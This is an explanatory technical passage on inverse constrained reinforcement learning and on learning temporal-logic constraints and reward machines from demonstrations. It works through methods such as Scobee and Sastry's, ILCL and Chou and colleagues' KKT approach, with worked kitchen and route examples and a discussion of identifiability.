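Banning both unused routes, as in the last row of the table, gives the demonstrations a probability of 1. In general, the likelihood is highest when C forbids everything the demonstrator did not do, but such a constraint is useless for any other task.

One remedy is to penalize each constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version that subtracts a weight α for each one. With α = 1, the learner would ban the best route, for a gain of 6.11, but not the worst, because also banning that route would gain only 0.63.

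Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds one ban at a time. Each candidate forbids a single state, action or feature.

1. For each candidate, compute the share of an unconstrained agent's runs that would break it at least once.
2. Discard any candidate that a demonstration breaks, and add the one with the largest share.
3. Recompute the agent's behaviour with that ban in force, and repeat.
4. Stop when the next ban would improve the fit by less than a threshold. The fit is the KL divergence between the demonstrated traces and the model's traces.

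This is a shortcut, since checking every combination of bans would take too long. Scobee and Sastry prove that two bans chosen this way remove at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair, and that larger sets remove at least 63% as much as the best set of the same size.

The result depends heavily on the threshold, which Scobee and Sastry set to 0.1 in their experiments. In the three-route example, the first ban reduces the divergence from 1.35 to 0.13, and the second reduces it to 0. The second reduction is just above 0.1, so the algorithm would ban the worst route too. The evidence for that ban is weak, because a demonstrator free to take the worst route would still choose the middle one five times in a row 53% of the time. The divergence also doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, so the algorithm would make the same decision with 500 of them, when the evidence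 would be much stronger.

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid, using 100 simulated trips from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. It correctly found bans on a feature, an action and some states, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading right has almost no reason to make that move. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could fit the data closely even though many of its bans were false.

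They also tested the algorithm on people, whose reward had to be learned first. They recorded people walking across an empty floor and used maximum-entropy IRL to learn a reward based on distance. They then put an obstacle on the floor and inferred constraints from the new walks. With data from 16 volunteers, the algorithm detected the obstacle in the middle of the floor. It did not ban every square the obstacle covered, but its bans made the remaining ones unlikely to be visited. It also added three spurious bans. Learning the reward before the constraint applies is sensible, but it requires a record of behaviour without the constraint.

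### A goal that leaves something out

If the known reward is incomplete, the learner may mistake a preference for a prohibition. In the five three-step kitchen demonstrations, the cook always washes before serving. Compared with random behaviour, the hygiene rule scores 0.76 and the stricter habit, "never serve before a first wash", scores 2.88. Compared with a cook who receives a reward of 1 per plate, the scores rise to 1.00 and 6.02.

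Knowing the goal makes the cook's habit of washing look even more like a rule. Each wash takes a step that the cook could have used to serve a plate, and someone who cared only about serving plates would rarely give that up. The cook may wash because the sink is by the door, but the reward doesn't include that convenience.

A counterexample also has a stronger effect under this model. One run such as n s n, in which the cook serves without washing, gives the habit a likelihood of 0. The model that allowed for mistakes needed such exceptions in more than about 18% of runs. But a single run in which the cook forgets to wash after handling meat also eliminates the hygiene rule. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method needs demonstrations free of violations, and that the likelihood is exact only when actions have predictable results.

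### Neural constraints and several tasks

A list of forbidden squares is impractical for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Anwar and colleagues (2020) started from Scobee and Sastry's likelihood and replaced the list with a neural network. The network gives each state-action pair a feasibility between 0 and 1, and a trace's feasibility is the product of the values for its steps. Training alternates between finding a policy that respects the current constraint and adjusting the network to make the demonstrations more likely. The policy's traces provide an estimate of Z, which is no longer practical to compute exactly.

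*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) relaxes the requirement that every run comply. Its constraints limit the average cost per run, so one run may exceed the limit if others stay below it. In the kitchen, such a constraint could limit dirty plates to an average of one per hundred shifts, but it could not guarantee that any particular shift would have none.

These methods can still forbid too much. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem by using demonstrations of several tasks that have different rewards but share a constraint. It sets up a *zero-sum game* between two programs, a policy player and a constraint player, in which one's gain is the other's loss. The policy player finds a policy that earns as much reward as possible under the current constraint. The constraint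 player then picks the constraint that the policies found so far have broken most compared with the expert.

For a single task, they prove that enough rounds produce a constraint under which a policy earns at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe, even if the expert isn't optimal. However, policies trained this way usually keep some randomness, so they occasionally visit every reachable state. The constraint player then does best by forbidding every state the expert didn't visit.

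Demonstrations of several tasks limit this. In the three-route example, the worst route for one errand may be the best for another. If the demonstrator takes that route on the second errand, no constraint shared by both errands can forbid it.

Kim and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but the experts treated them as forbidden, and the learner had to infer the walls' locations. A network trained on demonstrations for one goal inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Combining the outputs of ten separately trained networks also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze.

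When more tasks are unavailable, it still helps to know how much to trust a constraint. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) let the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and aim to return a constraint at least as strict as the true one with that probability. For each trace, their network estimates a distribution over the share of people who would judge it safe. The method uses a low value from that distribution, which the true share exceeds with 90% confidence.

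As a rough example, suppose four comparable demonstrations suggest that a trace is safe and nothing suggests otherwise. With a flat prior, the cautious estimate is 0.63, and it rises to 0.95 with forty such demonstrations. A small dataset therefore produces a strict constraint, which loosens as the user adds data. If the best policy under the constraint earns too little reward, the user knows to collect more demonstrations.

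Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, criticise multiplying feasibilities over a whole trace. The product for twenty steps with a feasibility of 0.95 each is only 0.36, so a long run can look unsafe even if no single step does. A trace with a doubtful step can also look better than a safe one, because a step with a feasibility of 0.5 halves the trace's weight, but one extra unit of reward multiplies it by 2.7.

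The SafeQIL algorithm estimates how closely each state resembles those in the demonstrations, and in unfamiliar states it replaces the task reward with a penalty. It also discourages assigning an action in an unfamiliar state a higher estimated value than the closest demonstrated step. The resulting policy can learn to return to familiar states, but the algorithm does not try to recover an explicit constraint that a person could read or check.

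Most of these methods attach a constraint to single states or state-action pairs. The network of Subramanian and colleagues is a partial exception because it can score a whole trace, though it outputs a number instead of a rule. The other methods could learn the hygiene rule only if the state already recorded whether the cook's hands are contaminated.

### ILCL: a game that returns a temporal formula

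Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL* (inverse logic-constraint learning), remove that requirement by making the constraint a temporal formula. Their logic resembles LTLf, but its propositions, such as "the distance to the blue region is more than 0.25", compare a measured quantity with a threshold. The learner has to find both the formula and the thresholds.

ILCL adapts the game of Kim and colleagues. One program mines a formula that accepts all the demonstrations and rejects as many traces from earlier policies as possible. Another trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can under that formula. ILCL then adds the new policy's compliant traces to the set that the next formula should reject.

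Suppose each run in the kitchen has four steps and starts with raw meat, and each plate is worth 1. The demonstrations are r w s s and r n w s. The game could go as follows.

| Formula in force | A trace with the most plates under it |
|---|---|
| none | r s s s |
| F w (wash at some point) | r s s w |
| X ¬s (the second step is not a serving) | r n s s |
| ¬s U w (no serving before a wash) | r w s s |

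Each policy gets its reward through a trace that the current formula wrongly allows, and the next formula rules that trace out. The game stops making progress at r w s s because that trace is a demonstration. An ordinary miner needs someone to supply rejected traces, while here the search for reward generates them. The final formula still isn't the full hygiene rule, since it accepts r w r s. Handling meat a second time adds no reward, so maximizing reward doesn't lead any policy to try it.

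The method also depends on the demonstrator being good at the task. If every demonstration contained only one plate, the method would add the hygienic trace r w s s to the traces to reject, and the miner would search for a rule that excludes it.

The miner gives each formula a fitness score equal to the share of generated traces that break it, or 0 if any demonstration breaks it. Suppose the generated traces are r s s s, r s s w and r n s s. Two of the three break F w and two break X ¬s, so each of these formulas scores 2/3. All three break ¬s U w, so it scores 1. All three also break "never serve", but it scores 0 because the demonstrations contain servings.

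The miner penalizes long formulas by subtracting from a formula's score an amount proportional to (n − 2)² times the average fitness of the current candidates, where n is the number of nodes in the formula's tree. Among the same candidates, a ten-node formula therefore loses 16 times as much as a four-node formula (64 versus 4).

The miner uses a genetic search that starts with simple formulas built from one or two propositions, such as G p and p U q, and adds random variations. Ten measured quantities already give 860 simple formulas, so the miner samples from them. For each formula, a numerical search chooses the thresholds that give the best fitness. The best formulas become parents of the next generation. The miner swaps branches between two parents, replaces or deletes nodes, or inserts a new operator. It stops when a formula accepts every demonstration and rejects every other trace,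 or when it reaches a limit of four or five mining steps.

**The policy step.** ILCL converts the formula into an automaton and adds the automaton's state to the robot's state, as with a reward machine. It then gives each finished trace a cost:

$$C'=\alpha\,C+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\min(v,\Upsilon)}{\Upsilon}$$

C is 1 if the trace breaks the formula and 0 otherwise. The number v is the size of the violation, taken from the satisfaction margin, and is 0 for a compliant trace. Υ caps v, and α sets the balance between C and the capped violation. With α = 0.5 and Υ = 1, a violation of 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.6, and a violation of 1 or more gives a penalty of 1. The graded part lets the learner detect when it is getting closer to compliance.

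When a cost is assigned only at the end of a run, it is hard to tell which step was wrong. ILCL therefore assigns each combination of state, automaton state and action the average cost of the recorded traces that contain it. Suppose breaking the hygiene rule has a cost of 1. Every trace with a serving in the contaminated state breaks the rule, so that serving has an average cost of 1. A serving in the clean state might appear in ten traces, two of which break the rule at some other step, for an average of 0.2. Without the automaton state, both kinds of serving would share one average.

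The policy then maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is a weight called a *Lagrange multiplier*. During training, the algorithm raises λ while the average cost is above a small threshold and lowers it when the cost is below.

The game converges in theory, but a few rounds may not be enough, and the last formula is not always the best. ILCL therefore compares the policies from all the rounds on the states in the demonstrations and returns the formula whose policy chooses actions closest to the expert's.

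### Learned formulas beside the true ones

Cho and colleagues tested ILCL on four simulated tasks. In two navigation tasks, an agent moved among coloured regions. In a third task, a roller wiped a surface, and in the fourth, a gripper inserted a peg into a shallow hole. The learner received 20 demonstrations for each navigation task and 100 for each of the others. The table gives an example formula learned for each task. Each colour stands for the distance to the nearest region of that colour, and "jaw" and "hole" stand for the peg's distance from each.

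| Task | True formula | Learned formula |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid red always, and blue until green | G(red > 0.2) ∧ (blue > 0.25 U green < 0.08) | (G(red > 0.205) ∧ blue > 0.267) U green < 0.081 |
| Visit red, green, blue in order | F(red < 0.06 ∧ F(green < 0.05 ∧ F(blue < 0.04))) | ((F blue < 0.041) U green < 0.049) U red < 0.061 |
| Press only while wiping | force < 0.05 U ((G force > 1.6) R (−0.1 < x < 0.1)) | (G force > 1.661) R (force < 0.062 U (−0.076 < x < 0.099)) |
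| Keep contact while inserting the peg | F(tilt > 34.88° ∧ (tilt < 4.217° R jaw < 0.0053) ∧ G(hole < 0.0072)) | F(tilt > 34.68° ∧ tilt < 39.44° ∧ (tilt < 0.241° R jaw < 0.0055) ∧ G(hole < 0.0072)) |

The learned thresholds are mostly close to the true ones. If G(red > 0.205) holds at the first step, it covers the rest of the run, so the first learned formula requires the agent to avoid red throughout, even though it appears to require this only until the agent reaches green. The second learned formula looks quite different from the true one, but it imposes the same order if the regions are far enough apart that the agent can't go from one to the next in a single step.

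Both navigation formulas are flawed because "until" is satisfied immediately if its second part is true at the start. The first formula lets an agent that starts in green enter red, and the second requires nothing of an agent that starts in red. The peg formula adds an upper limit of 39.44° on the tilt, which is probably harmless because a peg tilted further would usually pass through the permitted range on its way down. It also requires contact with the jaw until the peg is almost exactly straight, which is stricter than the true rule.

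ILCL had the lowest violation rate (the share of runs that break the rule for even a single step) in all four training environments, and it earned rewards similar to the expert's. It also had the lowest violation rates in new environments. In the first navigation task its violation rate was still 32.5%, but this was 50.4% lower than that of the best rival, a method that learns rewards for separate stages of a task. ILCL's violations were also the smallest on average.

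The methods of Malik and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues did much worse because they learn constraints on single states and actions. In the wiping and peg tasks, they earned high rewards largely by ignoring the constraint. These results are good evidence that history matters in these tasks, but weaker evidence that ILCL could discover a rule from scratch, because Cho and colleagues gave every method the measurements that appear in the true constraint.

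### Is a constraint just a large penalty?

ICRL uses three nested loops. The outer loop learns a constraint, the middle loop adjusts its weight λ, and the inner loop trains a policy. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the middle loop is unnecessary. The policy maximises r − λc, where r is the known reward and c is the learned cost. If the learner can return any positive multiple of c, it can learn the product λc directly. They prove that this is then equivalent to the original problem, so ordinary IRL can learn the penalty as a correction to the known reward.

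The three-route example supports this. A penalty of 2 on the best route gives the five demonstrations a log-likelihood of −2.04. A penalty of 5 gives −0.71, and a penalty of 10 gives −0.635, the same as a ban to three decimal places. A ban is the limit as the penalty grows, and five demonstrations are barely enough to distinguish a penalty of 5 from one of 10.

Hugessen and colleagues compared the approaches on five simulated bodies, such as a walker and a swimmer, with constraints mostly on how far the body could move in one direction. Their basic version of IRL generally broke the constraint less often than a standard ICRL method based on Malik and colleagues' work, and earned similar or higher rewards. With three modifications, it earned clearly higher rewards. The most useful modification was pushing the learned cost towards 0 on the expert's own behaviour. The results varied considerably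 between training runs, and the IRL version used a different algorithm to train its policies, which may explain some of its advantage. Hugessen and colleagues therefore don't conclude that IRL is always better.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) reply in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a penalty large enough for one reward may be too small for another. They agree that learning a penalty is more efficient. In their analysis, the bound on the number of samples is larger for inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) by a factor that includes 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

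In a version of their example, an unsafe path is worth 2 and a safe one is worth 1. The expert takes the safe path, and a penalty of 1.5 explains this by reducing the unsafe path's value to 0.5. If conditions change so that the unsafe path is worth 2.5 and the safe one 0.5, the same penalty reduces the unsafe path's value only to 1, which makes it the better choice. A ban on the unsafe state would exclude that path whatever it was worth.

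Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in four small grid worlds. The learned penalties worked in the original grids, where reaching the goal was worth 1. When the researchers raised that reward to between 2 and 15 and made movement less predictable, policies trained with the old penalties entered forbidden squares, while policies trained with the learned constraints avoided them. The guarantee applies only to hard constraints and to places forbidden both before and after the change. If some violation is acceptable, a learned cost no longer guarantees safety, though it is still more robust to changes in the reward than a fixed penalty.

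Hugessen and colleagues point out that a cost learned with IRL can still serve as a constraint in a new task, provided that training on that task sets a new penalty weight λ. The unsafe behaviour in Yue and colleagues' example comes from keeping the old penalty at its old size. So IRL may be a good way to learn the cost, as long as the machine that uses it treats it as a constraint. The cost must also be zero on permitted behaviour, since otherwise the constraint would forbid some of that too.

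Separating the penalty from the reward matters more when there are several tasks. Kim and colleagues use a different λ for each task, because a penalty that is large enough for one reward may be too small or unnecessarily large for another. A single sum of reward and penalty, learned from all the demonstrations together, doesn't allow the penalty to be adjusted for each task.

Even learning an explicit formula does not ensure that the policy will always obey it, because ILCL's policy step enforces the formula through a penalty weighted by λ. Cho and colleagues note that this softens the constraint, so the policy may still break the rule when the reward is high enough.

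## Identifiability: which rules and rewards demonstrations can tell apart

A rule or reward is *identifiable* if unlimited demonstrations would single it out. Otherwise, they leave a set of candidates that all predict the same behaviour. In the three-route example, five trips were too few to distinguish a penalty of 10 on the best route from an outright ban. Unlimited trips would distinguish them, because a demonstrator who faced only the penalty would still take that route about once in 9,200 trips.

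*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that two rewards leading to the same policy generate the same data with the same probabilities, so no algorithm that uses only the data can tell them apart.

### Potential shaping

The best-known source of this ambiguity for rewards is *potential shaping*. Pick any number η(s) for each state s, and change the reward for every move from s to s′ as follows:

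$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\eta(s)-\gamma\,\eta(s')$$

Each η is subtracted when the agent enters a state and added back, with the same discount, when it leaves. Only the η of the starting state survives in the total, and the agent can do nothing about that one. (In runs of fixed length, η also has to be zero at the end.)

Suppose a cook has contaminated hands, the run ends with the first serving, and γ = 0.9. Set η to −5 for the state "hands clean" and to 0 everywhere else.

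| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| wash contaminated hands | 0 | 4.5 |
| stand idle with clean hands | 0 | −0.5 |
| serve with clean hands | 1 | −4 |
| serve with contaminated hands | −2 | −2 |

Washing and then serving is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original reward and 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9 under the shaped one. Washing and then standing idle forever is worth 0 under both, and serving straight away is worth −2 under both, so the two cooks behave identically. But anyone who read the second column would conclude that the cook loves washing and hates serving, which is a problem for the idea that a learned reward reveals what somebody wants.

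### What maximum-entropy methods recover

Maximum-causal-entropy IRL removes most other ambiguities, including the reward of zero everywhere, because it uses how often the demonstrator chooses worse actions as evidence about the reward. For example, in a single choice between actions with rewards of 0 and 2, the model predicts that the demonstrator picks the better one 88% of the time, and ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2 recovers the difference in reward. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, in general, the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities is itself a reward that explains the behaviour, and that all other such rewards are shaped versions of it.

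That still leaves one free number per state. A reward for a kitchen with 100 states and four actions has 400 numbers, and perfect knowledge of the cook's policy leaves 100 of them undetermined. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that rewards are also undetermined in situations the demonstrator never encounters.

The result also depends on the form of the demonstrator's randomness. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) considers a demonstrator with the same rewards of 0 and 2 but a different formula for randomness, under which it always chooses the better action. A learner can then conclude only that the difference between the rewards is at least 1, so the more consistent demonstrator reveals less about them. The learner also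 has to assume how much randomness there is, because doubling both the rewards and the randomness leaves the behaviour unchanged.

More variety in the conditions helps where more data does not. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, pins the reward down to within a constant. The two cooks above show why. With γ = 0.5, the original cook still washes and serves, which is worth 0.5, compared with 0 for idling. For the shaped cook, washing and serving is worth 4.5 − 0.5 × 4 = 2.5, but washing and then idling forever is worth 4. This cook would wash and then stand there. Nobody can turn a dial to change a person's discount factor, of course, so in practice the useful half of the theorem is the one about environments. (New environments are also where leftover ambiguity can do harm.)

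### When a constraint holds the expert back

All this assumes that the demonstrator is free to follow the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the guarantee fails when a constraint restricts the demonstrator, even if the learner knows the constraint.

Their example again has two actions worth 0 and 2. Think of them as two roads, with a permit that allows the better road on at most three days in four. A free driver would take it 88% of the time. This driver takes it exactly 75% of the time, and the rewards that explain the behaviour are

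$$(r_1,r_2)=\left(\ln\tfrac14,\ \ln\tfrac34\right)+c\,(1,1)+\lambda\,(0,1),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

The term with c is potential shaping, which amounts to adding a constant when there is only one state. The term with λ is new and forms a *cone*, since λ can be arbitrarily large but not negative. With λ = 0, the better road is worth 1.10 more than the other. With λ = 0.90 it is worth 2 more, which is the true difference, and with λ = 50 it is worth about 51 more. Drivers with any of these rewards would use all that the permit allows and no more, so their records look the same.

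In general, each constraint that limits the demonstrator's behavior adds one such direction. A permit for 95% of days would add none, because the driver would stay at 88% anyway. With a permit for no days, the value of the better road could not be inferred from the demonstrations.

A learner that doesn't know about the permit takes the 75% at face value and concludes that the difference is 1.10, which excludes the true reward from its candidates. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for demonstrators with this kind of randomness, a constrained problem always has the same solution as an unconstrained one with a suitable penalty subtracted from the reward. So if both the reward and the constraint are unknown, demonstrations in one environment cannot show whether the demonstrator obeyed a limit or just had milder preferences.

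They also tested this in a 36-cell grid, where the expert could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two areas. The learners knew the expert's behaviour exactly. The table shows how much the behaviour produced by each learned reward differed from the expert's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap).

| Learner | Cells that may carry a reward | With the limits | Limits removed |
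|---|---|---|---|
| knows the limits | 20 on the edge | under 0.00001 | under 0.00001 |
| knows the limits | all 36 | under 0.00001 | 0.02 |
| ignores the limits | 20 on the edge | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| ignores the limits | all 36 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

The last learner imitates the expert well until the limits are removed. The first learner recovers the reward almost perfectly, but only because it was given the correct restriction that rewards occur only on the edge, which rules out the other rewards that would fit the demonstrations.

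### Rules that agree on every feasible trace

Two formulas are logically equivalent if they accept the same traces. A weaker relation, *equivalence in an environment*, matters more for learning. It holds when two formulas agree on every trace that can occur in that environment. No recording from the environment can then distinguish them, regardless of who made it or how badly the attempt went.

Suppose the only path from a kitchen's meat counter to the hatch runs through a washing station that rinses the cook's hands automatically. Nobody can break the hygiene rule there, so it is equivalent to the formula "true". The random satisfaction rate q is 1, so the likelihood score N ln(1/q) is zero for any number of demonstrations N. The rule also scores zero on Scobee and Sastry's measure, because it removes no possible trace. Failed runs would normally help, but they cannot occur in this kitchen.

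In less extreme kitchens, demonstrations can leave part of a rule unidentified. Suppose every run starts with raw meat and the cook never touches meat again. Of the nine feasible three-step traces, the hygiene rule holds on five, and "never serve before a first wash" holds on the same five. Telling the two rules apart requires a second delivery of meat, which makes the trace r w r s possible.

Under the model of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, unlimited data leaves ambiguity only between rules that agree on every feasible trace, at least when actions have predictable results. Every trace that satisfies the rule is more likely than chance and every other trace is less likely, so a learner with enough recordings could sort the feasible traces into the two groups by counting how often each occurs. No learner confined to one environment can narrow the rules down further.

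But this works only if the demonstrator produces all the permitted traces. A cook in a hurry always takes the quickest permitted route. Two rules can then disagree about many feasible traces and still be impossible to tell apart from the demonstrations, because this cook would not produce those traces under either rule.

### How much to assume about an efficient demonstrator

On the other hand, if a person tries to save effort, any extra effort they spend is evidence about the rules they are following. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) use this idea in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*. They assume that the demonstrator minimises a quantity such as path length while satisfying an unknown LTL formula. The formula's propositions are regions of space, and the learner may also have to infer their boundaries.

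Suppose a cook has to visit the sink and then the hatch, which are 3 metres apart. The first demonstration starts 2 metres from the sink and 4 from the hatch, so the cook walks 2 + 3 = 5 metres. The second starts 4 metres from the sink and 2 from the hatch, so the cook walks 4 + 3 = 7 metres.

| Candidate formula | Shortest walk, first start | Shortest walk, second start |
|---|---|---|
| true | 0 | 0 |
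| visit the sink or the hatch | 2 | 2 |
| visit both, in any order | 5 | 5 |
| visit the sink, then the hatch | 5 | 7 |

How many of these formulas we can rule out depends on how good we think the cook is. If we assume only that the demonstrations are *feasible*, meaning that they satisfy the formula and waste no steps between the places they happen to visit, we can't rule out any of the four, including the one that accepts everything.

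*Spec-optimality* is a stronger assumption. It means that the cook doesn't go out of the way to visit or avoid a region unless the formula requires it. The learner can check this one visit at a time. Cancelling the trip to the sink would shorten the second walk, and "visit the sink or the hatch" would still be true, so that formula is out, and so is "true". "Visit both, in any order" survives, because cancelling either visit would make it false. (A stricter version of the test changes several visits at once.)

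The strongest assumption is *global optimality*, under which no shorter path of any kind satisfies the formula. This assumption also rules out "any order", because going to the hatch first would have shortened the second walk from 7 metres to 5. The first demonstration could not rule it out, because the required order was also the shortest there. Chou and colleagues prove that the formulas left under global optimality are a subset of those left under spec-optimality, which are in turn a subset of those left under feasibility.

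Checking global optimality directly would mean ruling out every possible cheaper path for every possible formula. The method works up to it instead.

1. Find a formula of the current size that accepts the demonstrations and rejects every trace on a list, which starts empty.
2. Plan a path that satisfies this formula and costs less than one of the demonstrations.
3. If there is such a path, the demonstrator would have taken it had the formula been right. Add the path to the list and go back to step 1.
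4. If there is no such path for any demonstration, return the formula. If step 1 runs out of formulas, allow one more node.

The method uses Neider and Gavran's search for formulas, and the planner supplies the rejected traces. If the planner always finds a better path when one exists and the search includes the true formula, the method returns a shortest formula under which all the demonstrations are optimal. That formula may not be the true one. For example, the first kitchen demonstration alone could yield "any order".

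### Finding the edges of a region

To locate the regions, Chou and colleagues use the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions*, a standard test for whether a solution to a constrained problem could be improved by a small change. For a path x with cost c, and a constraint g(x, θ) ≤ 0 whose parameter θ is unknown, the main conditions are

$$\nabla c(x)+\lambda\,\nabla g(x,\theta)=0,\qquad \lambda\,g(x,\theta)=0,\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

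The multiplier λ measures how strongly the constraint affects the path. The first condition means that a constraint must oppose any small change to the path that would lower the objective. The second means that λ can be nonzero only where the path is at the constraint's boundary.

For example, suppose somebody crosses a room along a path that bends just far enough to reach a height of 3 on the floor plan. If the rule is "reach at least height h", the constraint is h − y ≤ 0, where y is the height of the bend. A lower bend would shorten the path and so reduce the cost function, which means λ must be positive. The path therefore touches the constraint boundary, and h = 3. If h were 2, the person would have turned back sooner.

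A rival method, TeLEx, looks for any region that fits the data tightly. On a small problem of this kind, it returned a different region for each starting point of its search, while the KKT conditions gave the correct region. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) uses the same conditions to recover constraints from existing demonstrations, without the trial-and-error exploration that many ICRL methods need.

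Human demonstrations are not exactly optimal. The learner can minimise the total error in the KKT conditions instead of requiring it to be zero, but small deviations in the path then shift the recovered edges. The structure of the formula is less sensitive to them. Chou and colleagues allow a demonstration's cost to exceed the optimum by up to a fraction δ, and reject a formula only if it permits a path whose cost is below the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ.

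Suppose the second cook in the kitchen wanders a little and walks 7.5 metres. With δ = 0, the learner would reject the true rule, because it permits a walk of 7 metres. With δ = 0.1, the threshold is about 6.8 metres, so the learner keeps the true rule and still rejects "any order". With δ = 0.5, the threshold falls to 5 metres, and the learner accepts "any order" too. An extended version, *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2021), estimates δ by fitting a distribution to the costs of repeated attempts. From 25 simulated attempts at one task, it estimated δ at 0.008, and the true value was 0.007.

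### What the experiments recovered

In the first test of the whole method, a simulated robot had to visit a mug, a coffee machine and a goal in that order while avoiding two obstacles. From one demonstration, the learner missed the rule that the coffee machine comes before the goal, because the shortest route on that floor plan visited them in that order anyway. Adding one demonstration on a second floor plan was enough to fix this, because there the demonstrator had to double back to reach the coffee machine first. With both demonstrations, the learner tried and rejected a formula that allowed any order, then returned the true one.

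For a simulated robot arm that prepares a drink, Chou and colleagues recorded two human demonstrations in virtual reality and set δ to 0.7. The third candidate formula was correct. It left out an irrelevant hand-over area that both demonstrations passed through. Passing through it made the demonstrations no less optimal, so no rule was needed to explain it. A learner that compares human behaviour with random behaviour could easily have inferred a rule from this, as happened with the fork that was usually placed before the spoon.

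In a third test, a simulated quadrotor had to visit three regions and stay out of a building. Nobody told the learner which region was which. After one demonstration, it swapped the building with one of the regions to visit. After two, it recovered the correct formula, and after all four, it also recovered the exact regions and the weights in the cost function.

The 2021 version adds a real robot arm that delivers groceries. The learner was given one demonstration in virtual reality and 15 propositions, nine of them about irrelevant objects. It rejected 13 formulas and returned the correct one after five minutes. The arm then carried out the task in a room with different furniture. This is impressive, but to save time, Chou and colleagues had fixed the formula's parts in advance: four "and"s, four copies of an operator they had defined for this task, one ordering operator and one "eventually".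 The true formula uses all of these except the "eventually". The learner had to work out how to connect the parts and which propositions to attach, which is a much smaller problem than finding a formula from scratch.

### Recovering a reward machine

When rewards depend on past events, the ambiguities combine because the learner sees neither the rewards nor the state of the machine that generates them. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) asked how much a learner can recover if it knows how the demonstrator would act in every state after every sequence of labels up to some length.

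If the demonstrator acts differently in the same environment state after two different histories, the machine must be in different states after those histories. For example, a cook at the hatch who serves after r w but turns back to the sink after r must be remembering something. The learner collects all such pairs of histories and uses a SAT solver to find the smallest machine that ends in different states for the two histories in each pair. It then fits rewards to that machine with ordinary IRL.

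Two machines are *policy-equivalent* if they lead to the same behaviour after every history, so no demonstrations can tell them apart. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S| × u² are enough to recover the true machine up to this equivalence, where |S| is the number of states in the environment and u is the largest number of states the machine might have. When two candidate machines run side by side, there are at most |S| × u² combinations of the environment state and the two machine states. A longer history must repeat a combination, and cutting out the loop gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination. Any difference in behaviour that appears after a longer history therefore also appears after one within this length.

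The bound is loose. For a robot patrolling four rooms on a 16-square grid, the bound is 16 × 4² = 256, but histories of length 6 were enough. The solver found six machines, all identical to the true one except for the names of their states.

Another example shows that demonstrations may not reveal whether a prohibition was broken. A robot had to stack blocks in configuration a and then b without passing through a bad configuration d. Success earned 1 at every step from then on, while passing through d earned 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. After either outcome, the robot's actions no longer affected its reward, so it moved at random and behaved identically in both cases. More than 1,000 machines with up to four states fit the policy. The smallest had three states, one fewer than the true machine. A three-state machine can reproduce the robot's behaviour, but its states don't show which runs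 broke the rule.

These results assume exact knowledge of the policy after every history. Shehab and colleagues leave open how many demonstrations it takes to estimate it.

### Are rules easier to identify than rewards?

Part of the advantage of rules over rewards seems to come from logic. Potential shaping has no counterpart for rules, because a whole trace either satisfies a rule or violates it, and there are no per-step numbers to shift. A rule also has no scale to get wrong.

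This advantage is smaller than it seems, though. Shaping changes the return of each trace only by an amount that depends on the starting state, so the ambiguity is harmless in the original environment. Ambiguity between formulas that are equivalent in an environment is also harmless there. Both kinds of ambiguity can cause errors when the environment changes.

The rest of the apparent advantage comes from what people give rule learners, starting with a small hypothesis class. There are 64 three-step kitchen traces, and a rule can accept or reject each one, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible rules. A cook who always does r w s supplies only one distinct trace, however long the recording lasts, and 2⁶³ rules accept it. The template "after a, no b until c" has only 24 fillings, and that one trace already excludes five of them. But a reward learner also benefits from a small class, as the first row of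 the grid experiment shows.

The second is a vocabulary of propositions supplied in advance. If "wash" is not among them, the class of candidate rules doesn't include the hygiene rule, and even unlimited data will only lead the learner to the best incorrect rule in the class.

The third assumption, a known reward or cost, probably matters most. Chou and colleagues can treat a detour as evidence of a rule because they know that the demonstrator dislikes walking. They can also learn a few unknown weights in the cost, as they did for the quadrotor, but in general the search over costs might then never end. If the cost is completely unknown, a detour to the sink could equally mean that the demonstrator likes the view from the window.

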